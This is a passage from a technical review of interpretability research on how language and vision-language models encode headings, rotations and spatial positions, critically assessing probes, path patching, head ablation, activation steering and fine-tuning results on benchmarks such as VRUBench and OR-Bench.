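### Edits that work in reverse

Editing the encoded wrist angle had the opposite effect to editing the taxi's compass. The researchers trained a small network to map the hidden states onto a circle, rotated the point by 20° or 40° in either direction, and converted it back into a hidden state. MolmoBot then turned the wrist in the direction opposite to the edit, by 0.33° for each degree of the edit. When they kept the edit in place over 32 steps, the wrist ended up rotated in that opposite direction by 1.0 to 1.3 times the edited angle.

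One would expect this if the hidden state encodes where the wrist is rather than where it should go. Warming a thermostat's sensor makes the room colder for the same reason. The taxi's compass encodes the direction it should travel, so the taxi travels in the edited direction.

The next turn is the goal bearing minus the heading, so raising the encoded goal bearing by 30° should add 30° to the turn, while raising the encoded heading by 30° should subtract 30°. An experimenter who raises the encoded heading and expects the turn to increase too would mistake the decrease for a failed edit.

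MolmoBot's vision-language model also encodes something like a goal bearing, which it has to extract from the pictures. At layer 21, a linear probe predicted the three-dimensional direction from the hand to the target object with a median error of 11.7°. Always predicting the average direction gave an error of 33.1°, and predicting the correct average for each scene gave 19.0°, so the encoded direction evidently follows changes within a scene. The study decoded the direction but did not edit it, so there is no evidence yet that the action component uses it as the taxi network uses its compass.

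### Navigation without a readable bearing

A robot can also navigate fairly well using an internal vector from which linear probes can read almost no geometry. In *LCLA*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) first trained a "teacher" network to drive a small wheeled robot to an object. The teacher's input includes the sine and cosine of the goal's bearing relative to the robot's heading. They then trained an adapter to predict the teacher's hidden state, a vector of 256 numbers, from a camera image and a written instruction. The adapter takes features from SigLIP2, a frozen image and text encoder. The teacher's remaining layers turn the predicted vector into wheel speeds.

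A linear probe on the teacher's hidden state recovered the bearing with a mean error of 0.03°, but this shows only that the hidden state preserves the bearing it was given as input. For the predicted vector, the *R*² for the goal's relative position and distance was near zero, and Subedi and colleagues report no separate bearing error. Nevertheless, the two vectors led to the same steering direction in 84.3% of held-out states, and the wheel speeds they produced correlated at 0.56 for the left wheel and 0.60 for the right. The robot reached its goal in 90.4% of simulated attempts in the room where it was trained and in 80.5% in a new room.

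Subedi and colleagues conclude that the predicted vector keeps the information the controller needs without reconstructing the geometry. The 84.3% agreement with the teacher is weak evidence for this on its own, because they give no baseline. If the teacher steered left in most test states, always steering left would also agree with it most of the time. The success rate in the new room is better evidence, since a robot could hardly reach so many goals without information about which side they are on.

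At least two explanations could reconcile this with the failed probes. The information may be in a form that the teacher's later layers can use but a weighted sum can't extract. The range of bearings may also have been narrow. During the teacher's training, the robot started within about 29° of facing its goal, and if the probing runs began the same way, even moderate errors could bring *R*² close to zero. A probe for the sign of the bearing, reported with its chance level, would be more informative. In any case, the vector comes from a small adapter, so the result doesn't show what the layers of a language model encode.

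Some navigation models are trained directly to track heading. *StageVLN* (2026) describes one that learns to predict how far its orientation has changed between an earlier camera frame and the current one. At a chosen layer, the method averages each frame's visual tokens, and a small network uses these averages to predict the change as a vector. Training minimises 1 − cos(error), which is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 for the opposite direction. The stated reason is that geometric features of the current view do not teach the model how orientation changes from step to step. The predicted quantity is heading in the strict sense, but as with Cambrian-P's camera poses, a successful probe would mostly confirm that the training worked.

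### What a circular layout proves

Hidden states arranged in a circle may match the geometry of headings without being the mechanism that updates them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found such circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days or months, and that the circles represent time continuously. If so, a model could add a turn to a heading in the same way, by moving the state around a circle. Two later studies of Llama-3.1-8B cast doubt on both the use of circles for addition and the continuous representation of time.

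*Arithmetic in the Wild* found that this model adds months as ordinary numbers. The circle is present throughout the layers at the token that names the starting month. The model computes the sum at layer 18 on the last token, but probes could not reliably find a circle there until layers 22 to 25. The same 28 neurons at layer 18 add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The model therefore stores months in a circle but adds them without using it. The study did not test Mistral 7B, so it doesn't rule out the original account for that model.

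In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether positions between the days on a model's weekday circle mean anything. They moved the hidden state around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Adding a clock time to the prompt shifted the state by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the state halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

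A ring fitted through a few known headings therefore gives little evidence about the angles between them. VRUBench has only four headings, and four points arranged in a square fit a circle whether or not the model encodes the angles in between. To show a continuous code, researchers would have to fit the probe on some angles, test it on others, and check that moving the hidden state between two known headings produces answers that match the intermediate angle.

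### Circles and spheres from word statistics

A circle may also come from the statistics of text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, January and February appear together about as often as November and December. So in a table of these frequencies, each row is roughly the row above shifted by one place.

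The main patterns (eigenvectors) of such a table are always waves. Word embeddings, the vectors that simple models learn for words, approximately keep the strongest patterns and discard the rest. For the months, the strongest is a wave with one cycle per year. Its cosine and sine give month *m* the coordinates

(cos(2π*m*/12), sin(2π*m*/12)),

which lie on a circle. The circle survives even if one removes every sentence that mentions two months. Karkada and colleagues explain this by a hidden variable that shapes the statistics of many words at once, which for months could be the season.

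The hidden states of language models also reflect the positions of objects in the night sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They used a linear regression on the hidden states to predict the positions on the celestial sphere of objects it had not been trained on. It worked well in six of the models, where its best *R*² ranged from 65% to 85% and its lowest median error from 12° to 21°.

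It is unclear what the models use the sphere for, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave the question open. The signal was weak when the prompts were about other things, such as an object's age or discoverer. In the seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, the sphere was much harder to decode. Yet when asked directly for coordinates, that model placed over 70% of the objects within 1° of their true positions, so it evidently does not need a clear sphere to give accurate positions.

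Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the argument about months to other symmetries. They measure how strongly two words *x* and *y* are associated by

*M* = (*P*_xy − *P*_x *P*_y) / (½ (*P*_xy + *P*_x *P*_y)),

where *P*_x and *P*_y are the frequencies of the words and *P*_xy is the frequency with which they occur close together. Suppose that *M* depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky. The embeddings then consist of spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere what sine and cosine waves are to a circle. The three simplest are the ordinary *x*, *y* and *z* coordinates, so together they form a sphere. The next five describe finer patterns. Storan and colleagues found the predicted order of patterns in five of the seven models, and they argue that the representation is richer than the plain sphere first reported.

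Storan and colleagues also reproduced a rough sphere from four astronomy books totaling 131,000 tokens. The average cosine similarity between objects' predicted and true positions was 0.55 for the books, against 0.22 after shuffling the objects, and 0.92 for Mistral Large 2, the model they examined most closely. The result for the books is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose these four from 24 by testing whether word associations correlated with true positions in the sky. Their theorems are about word embeddings, and extending them to hidden states relies on the resemblance between the two.

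Even so, the books show that counting which names occur together can produce a rough map of the sky, even though the method involves no observer and no rotation. Similarly, if "north" occurs near "east" and "west" more often than near "south", the four words may form a ring in a model that has never tracked a heading.

A ring would be evidence of updating only if changing just the earlier turns moved the hidden state around it. The taxi's compass passes a comparable test, because the predicted bearing changes as the taxi moves while the destination token stays the same.

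## Interventions on pretrained models: attention heads, directions and retraining

Beckmann and colleagues edited the taxi's compass, but no published experiment seems to have done the same to an encoded heading in a pretrained language model. Researchers have switched off attention heads, changed related directions in the hidden states, and retrained parts of the models. These interventions show what affects the models' answers, but they give only indirect evidence of whether the models use the heading that probes decode.

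### Path patching

Yang and colleagues used path patching to look for the attention heads responsible for a model's answers on VRUBench. They ran the model on an item and then on a copy in which the last turn goes the other way. In one item, the observer starts facing a trash can, turns left by 90° and sees a plant, turns back, and turns left by 90° again. The correct answer is "plant", but if the last turn goes right, it is "unknown". They then repeated the original run, replacing a single head's output with its output from the run with the flipped turn and keeping the original outputs of all the other heads.

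The measure is a difference between two logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Let *D* be the logit for the original answer minus the logit for the flipped item's answer. The normalised effect of a head is

*φ* = (*D*(patched) − *D*(original)) / (*D*(flipped) − *D*(original)).

*φ* is 0 if replacing the head's output changes nothing, and 1 if it moves the difference *D* all the way to its value in the flipped run. If *D* is 2 in the original run, −1 in the flipped run and 1.4 after patching, *φ* is −0.6 / −3 = 0.2. Yang and colleagues averaged *φ* over all pairs in which the two answers differ. They mention no minimum for the denominator, so pairs that the model barely distinguishes could strongly influence the average.

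In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only a few heads had a noticeable effect, most of them in layers 21 to 28. Heads in early layers had almost no effect. The colour scale of the published map runs from -0.2 to 0.2, which suggests that even the strongest heads change the difference by only about a fifth. The results for LLaMA2-7B-chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B were similar.

The lack of early heads is largely due to the method. For example, a head in layer 10 might help work out the heading at a line break. That information can reach the last token only if a later head copies it there, but the test holds all later heads at their original outputs. It therefore finds heads that affect the answer fairly directly and misses earlier heads that pass information to them. Finding those would require patching the paths from early heads to the key heads.

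Another limitation is that Yang and colleagues flipped only the last turn, because flipping an earlier one could contradict the objects named later in the text. They also didn't change the angles, because "0", "90" and "180" can split into different numbers of tokens. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a model adds up the earlier turns.

It also mostly tests the choice between "unknown" and an object. Flipping the direction of a 0°, 180° or 360° turn leaves the answer unchanged, so every usable pair ends in a turn of 90° or 270°. If the simulation draws all sides and angles equally often, "unknown" is one of the two answers in about 78% of these pairs, and in all of those with two turns. The key heads may therefore have more to do with whether the observer has faced a direction before than with which object is there.

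### Four heads and their roles

Yang and colleagues assigned roles to four of the key heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B based on the tokens each attends to. Head 22.1 (head 1 in layer 22), which they call a proposal head, attends to all the candidate answers, including the word "unknown" in the task description. Heads 23.11 and 26.14, which they call answer decision heads, attend mainly to the answer the model then gives. Head 27.14 attends strongly to "unknown".

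The paper's main example for these roles is the item with the trash can and the plant, in which head 26.14 attends to "plant". But this item, like the five-turn avocado item, can be solved by matching repeated text, because a trash can followed by a 90° left turn had already led to "plant". Items without such repetition would be a better test.

Attention also shows only which positions a head reads from, not what it does with the information. Yang and colleagues suggest that head 22.1 passes the candidates on to the decision heads, but they measured each head's effect on the output, not on other heads.

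The evidence for the role of head 27.14 is better because Yang and colleagues also switched it off. The share of "unknown" answers then fell from 65.8% to 40.7%, much closer to the roughly 35% of items for which "unknown" is correct. They don't report whether accuracy improved. When they told the model to use an unrelated word such as "sad" for undetermined cases, the head did not attend strongly to that word, but it did attend to the Chinese translation of "unknown". The head therefore seems to respond to the word's meaning. They suspect that training models to admit uncertainty produced this head, and they could test this by looking for it in a version of the model from before that training.

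### Switching off more heads

To check the ranking from path patching, Yang and colleagues switched off the highest-ranked heads by multiplying their weights by a very small number. The table shows the accuracy on VRUBench, in per cent, after switching off these heads and after switching off the same number of random heads.

| Heads switched off | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked heads | 48.7 | 40.7 | 37.7 | 35.1 | 34.6 |
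| Random heads | 48.7 | 47.8 | 48.2 | 47.2 | 47.7 |

The highest-ranked heads clearly matter for the task, since without 12 of them the model does about as well as a program that always answers "unknown". However, the random heads are a weak control. If Yang and colleagues drew them from the whole model, only about 29% would come from the last eight layers, where most of the key heads are. Switching off any 12 heads in those layers might do more damage than switching off 12 elsewhere.

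*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a stricter control, which draws the same number of random heads from each layer as the selected set contains. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) adds a second control, which matches random heads by how strongly they attend to the image. It tested eight sets of heads by removal, and seven had a larger effect than all 20 random draws of either kind. The eighth did not have a larger effect than every draw matched by layer. The VRUBench heads would thus have a good chance of passing similar controls. For them, the second control would use random heads that attend equally strongly to the candidate answers.

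Even a strict control would show only that these heads matter for the answer. A head that copies object names is necessary for naming an object, whether or not the model represents the observer's heading.

### Do the models know the heading but lose the object?

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the heading, but that the key heads fail to bind it to the object in that direction, so the models name the wrong object. The evidence is indirect, because the probes read hidden states at the line breaks after each turn, while path patching measures effects on the later answer. Neither method shows that the key heads read the encoded heading, so combining the two results assumes that the decodable heading is also used. *COMPASS* (2026), a study of heads that help with mathematics problems, warns that heads chosen for decodability alone may have the opposite of the intended effect.

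The models' errors also fit the claim poorly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 51.3% of the items wrong. It answers "unknown" about 30 percentage points too often, so on at least about 30% of all items it gives that answer when the text names an object in that direction. Wrongly chosen objects therefore account for at most about two fifths of its errors.

A failure of binding could still explain some of the "unknown" answers, because a model that can't find the object for a heading might answer "unknown" instead. But a wrong or missing heading would also explain them, as would a general preference for "unknown". The result for head 27.14 suggests that there is such a preference.

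Asking for the heading instead of the object is a simple way to separate these explanations. An and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of turns that mention no objects, and it chose the final direction no better than chance. That model, at least, evidently fails before it has to find any object. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the heading in VRUBench texts would test Yang and colleagues' binding claim in its original setting.

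### What an edited heading would show

The most direct test would change the encoded heading without changing the text. In the five-turn avocado item, the observer ends up facing the router at 270°, and the remote is at 180°. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answers "router". An experimenter could replace the part of the hidden state that encodes 270° with its average value for 180°. If the model then answered "remote", it would have to be using the encoded heading and linking it to the right object. Its errors on other items would then more likely come from wrong headings. If a probe decoded 180° after the edit but the model still answered "router", the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have failed to link the new heading to the remote, the edit might have targeted the wrong token or layer, or the model might have found "router" by matching repeated text.

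Editing the model's encoded heading after one turn could show whether it keeps a running heading. If it does, it should apply the next turn to the edited heading, not the original one. This test would require texts that don't name an object after each turn, because a familiar object would reveal the true heading.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran this kind of test on a puzzle with eight states in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write the current state after each move. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves, and they changed this bit in the hidden state at layer 12 without changing the written text. In the two versions of the puzzle, the model's next state followed the edited bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after equally complex edits in random directions. When they also changed the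 next move, the next state changed to match, so the model was computing from the edited state and not just being pushed towards a particular answer.

One version of the puzzle has the same structure as the symmetries of a square, which include the four rotations used in VRUBench. Shih and colleagues trained their models to write out every state, whereas models in VRUBench's direct setting do not write down the heading and have not been trained to track it. The experiment provides a template for editing a heading, but no evidence about what the edit would do.

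Two interventions can have similar effects on a model's output while changing quite different things inside it, so a changed answer doesn't show what the intervention changed. Shih and colleagues also tried ordinary steering on one version of the puzzle, adding a single vector built from the average outputs of selected heads. This produced the desired next state in 64.3% of new cases. But the vector was more than twice as large as the corresponding edit of the state, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the part of the hidden state that encodes the bit.

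*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes adding vectors for directions such as "left" and "above" to the hidden state at the last token, then asking the model where an object is. It takes the results as evidence that the model uses its spatial representation. But a vector added right before the answer may just make the word "left" more likely. The paper's explanation for why "in front of" was harder to steer is that the phrase has several tokens. This suggests that the vectors are at least partly tied to words.

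### Positions that pretrained models do use

For the position of objects, there is much better evidence that pretrained models use what they encode. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) gave models scenes with two or three objects, as pictures or as text, and asked whether one object was left or right of another, or above or below it. They tested LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral, and the language models these are built on.

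From each object's hidden state, they subtracted the average state for objects of the same shape and colour, then averaged the results for each position. They added the difference between two positions' averages to the hidden states where the question mentions the objects, as if the objects had changed places. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched to the opposite relation at the most effective layer.

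| | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5-8B | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 75.0 | 93.8 | 87.5 |
| Text | 53.6 | 87.0 | 82.3 |
| Text, underlying language model | 47.4 | 65.1 | 46.4 |

Random vectors of the same size had much weaker effects, as did vectors from shuffled positions. Song and colleagues also inserted the vectors in middle layers at the mentions of the objects, well before the answer, so it is less likely that the vectors merely promote a word. They did not test whether the model would apply a further described change to the edited positions.

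Song and colleagues also traced the information through the model by swapping hidden states between scenes. The swaps had the largest effect at the picture or description in early layers, at the objects named in the question in middle layers, and at the last token in late layers. They found a separate direction for an object's role in the question, which matters because "Is A left of B?" and "Is B left of A?" have opposite answers. Disrupting this direction made the correct answer less likely, while strengthening it made the models more consistent between such pairs of questions, by up to 8.8 percentage points on photographs or descriptions of them.

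These models can therefore bind a position to an object and to its role. But the questions name both objects, so the model only has to look up where each one is. A VRUBench item requires the opposite lookup, from a heading to an object that the question doesn't name. The model also has to calculate that heading, whereas the positions here are stated in the text or visible in the picture. "Left" and "right" describe places in a scene, so the results don't show whether the models encode an observer's rotation.

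### Removing a direction related to angle

The closest experiment on rotation itself removes a direction from the hidden states. *Mental Rotation or Pattern Matching?*, a 2026 study of LLaVA-1.5-7B, tests whether the model can tell a rotated object from its mirror image, as Mason and colleagues did with vision encoders. The model's decision margin, which measures how strongly it favours one answer over the other, varied systematically with the angle of rotation, mainly when the object was rotated but not mirrored. The study also identified a direction in the middle layers whose activity varied with the model's behaviour.

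Removing a direction is a simple operation. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which is about how models encode the language of a text, gives the usual formula. With a factor *α* for the strength, it becomes

*h*′ = *h* − *α* ((*h* − *μ*) · *d*) *d*,

where *h* is the hidden state, *μ* its average and *d* a vector of length one in the chosen direction. At *α* = 1, every hidden state has the same value along *d*, and everything at right angles to *d* stays the same. At *α* = 0.5, the differences along *d* are half as large.

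In the LLaVA study, the relationship between angle and margin became flatter as the intervention grew stronger. This is better evidence than a probe alone could give, but the study's abstract gives no effect sizes and mentions no control with random directions. That control is important because any damage that pushes all the margins towards zero would also flatten the line. If removing a random direction left the line as steep as before, such damage would not explain the result.

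The direction may encode visual similarity rather than rotation. The further an object turns, the less the two views usually resemble each other. A direction for visual similarity would therefore vary with the angle, and removing it would flatten the same line even if the model never estimated a rotation. This is the "pattern matching" in the paper's title. Comparing pairs with the same angle but different visual similarity would help to separate the two explanations. The claim in the abstract is limited to structured spatial processing and does not extend to human-like mental rotation.

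### Training only 32 heads

Yang and colleagues also tried to repair the key heads. They generated about 20,000 new items with the same program and fine-tuned only the 32 heads with the largest effects, about 4% of the heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For comparison, they fine-tuned all the weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent on VRUBench, SpinBench questions about viewpoint in pictures, the knowledge test MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard.

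| | VRUBench | SpinBench | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained on the task | 48.7 | 44.8 | 60.3 | 49.2 |
| 32 heads | 78.7 | 48.4 | 60.3 | 48.4 |
| All weights | 96.3 | 47.3 | 55.6 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained on the task | 37.6 | 46.7 | 62.5 | 25.5 |
| 32 heads | 80.1 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 26.2 |
| All weights | 88.5 | 46.2 | 61.5 | 19.7 |

Full training works best on VRUBench but lowers the 7B model's score on BIG-Bench Hard by 13.4 points. Training 32 attention heads largely avoids such losses and takes about half the computing time.

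This could mean that the late heads were at fault, but there are other possible explanations. If most of the 32 heads are in layers 21 to 28, the earlier layers barely change, and their output is enough for 78.7% accuracy. That output includes the side and angle of every turn, which probes could read almost perfectly, so the retrained heads might have learned to add up the turns themselves instead of reading a heading that was already there. They might also have learned to answer "unknown" less often. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 42.5 points even though it gave little sign of tracking heading before training, when its scores looked much like those of a program that always answers "unknown".

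Yang and colleagues also switched off random heads, but they did not train 32 other heads for comparison. The selected heads contain about 60 million weights, which may be enough to learn the task wherever they are in the model. Training 32 random heads from the same layers, and 32 from early layers, would show whether path patching identified the right heads to train. After full training, path patching identified more key heads than before, including some that had mattered little, so the training seems to have created new mechanisms more than it repaired a few faulty heads.

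High scores after training don't show that a model has learned a general rule for turns either. The answer depends only on the changes of heading, and each turn has four possible changes. Five turns therefore give 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, while the training data contain about 5,000 five-turn items. Most test sequences must therefore have appeared in training with different objects, and a model could memorize which earlier object to copy for each sequence. Testing on six or seven turns would show whether it had learned to add up the turns.

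Training on text had at best a small and uneven effect on vision, as measured by SpinBench. Training 32 heads raised the 7B model's score by 3.6 points but the 3B model's by only 0.3, and full training lowered the 3B model's score by 0.5. Yang and colleagues nevertheless see these scores as evidence that training on text also helps with vision.

### Giving the rotation back as text

Wang and colleagues' method, RotationCue, gives a vision-language model a text description of an object's rotation without retraining the model. It takes the patch vectors of two photographs from layer 8 of the model's vision encoder. A small trained network, the decoder, uses these vectors to predict whether the photographs show the same object, whether it has rotated, and whether the rotation is small, medium or large. RotationCue then adds the prediction to the prompt.

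They trained the decoder on two other collections of objects and tested it on OR-Bench. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the eight tasks for different cues in the same format.

| | No cue | Model's own guess | RotationCue | Cue from another item | True cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8 | 48.6 | 58.0 | 44.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.3 | 47.1 | 54.9 | 38.7 | 63.6 |
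| InternVL3.5-8B | 43.0 | 47.4 | 50.9 | 42.9 | 59.6 |

RotationCue adds 7.9 to 12.6 points. Shuffling the cues between items removes the benefit, so the models respond to the cues' content. However, part of the gain comes from the format. When the models had to fill in the three fields themselves before answering, their scores rose by 1.8 to 4.8 points. For InternVL3.5-8B, this was more than half of the total gain.

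The cue contains the answer to two of the eight tasks (rotated or not, and small, medium or large). Without these two tasks, the average gain is 10.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 11.0 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 5.6 for InternVL3.5-8B. The models can therefore use the cue for other questions, such as which of two rotations is larger.

The models don't seem to combine the cue with finer information from the pictures. When the cue was correct and the object had rotated, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at choosing the exact angle rose from 19.4% to 40.3%. But a correct cue leaves only two possible angles for a small rotation (30° and 45°) and three for a medium or large one. If all eight angles were equally common, choosing at random among those left would be right 37.5% of the time. The cue alone could therefore account for nearly all of the 40.3%.

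Wang and colleagues describe the method as recovering information that the model already has. The features are already in the model, but the decoder computes the rotation between the two photographs, which is a large part of the task. Nothing represents that rotation yet at layer 8. The decoder receives both sets of features, their differences and their products, and learns from labelled examples how to compare them.

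The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B learned from the same outside collections as RotationCue, so labels alone don't account for RotationCue's larger average gain over all eight tasks (11.2 points, compared with 4.4). The fine-tuned model did much better on small, medium and large rotations (85.2%, compared with 66.7% for the model with RotationCue), but it did worse than before on some tasks. Stating the rotation as text may help mainly because the model can apply it to many questions without learning a new response for each.

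One could test how much the gain depends on the model's own features by training the same decoder on a different encoder, such as DINOv2, and passing its predictions to the same vision-language model. If the gain were equally large, RotationCue would show that these models can reason with a rotation once it is stated in words, but would reveal little about what their own encoders contribute. A decoder trained on an encoder with random weights would provide the lower baseline.
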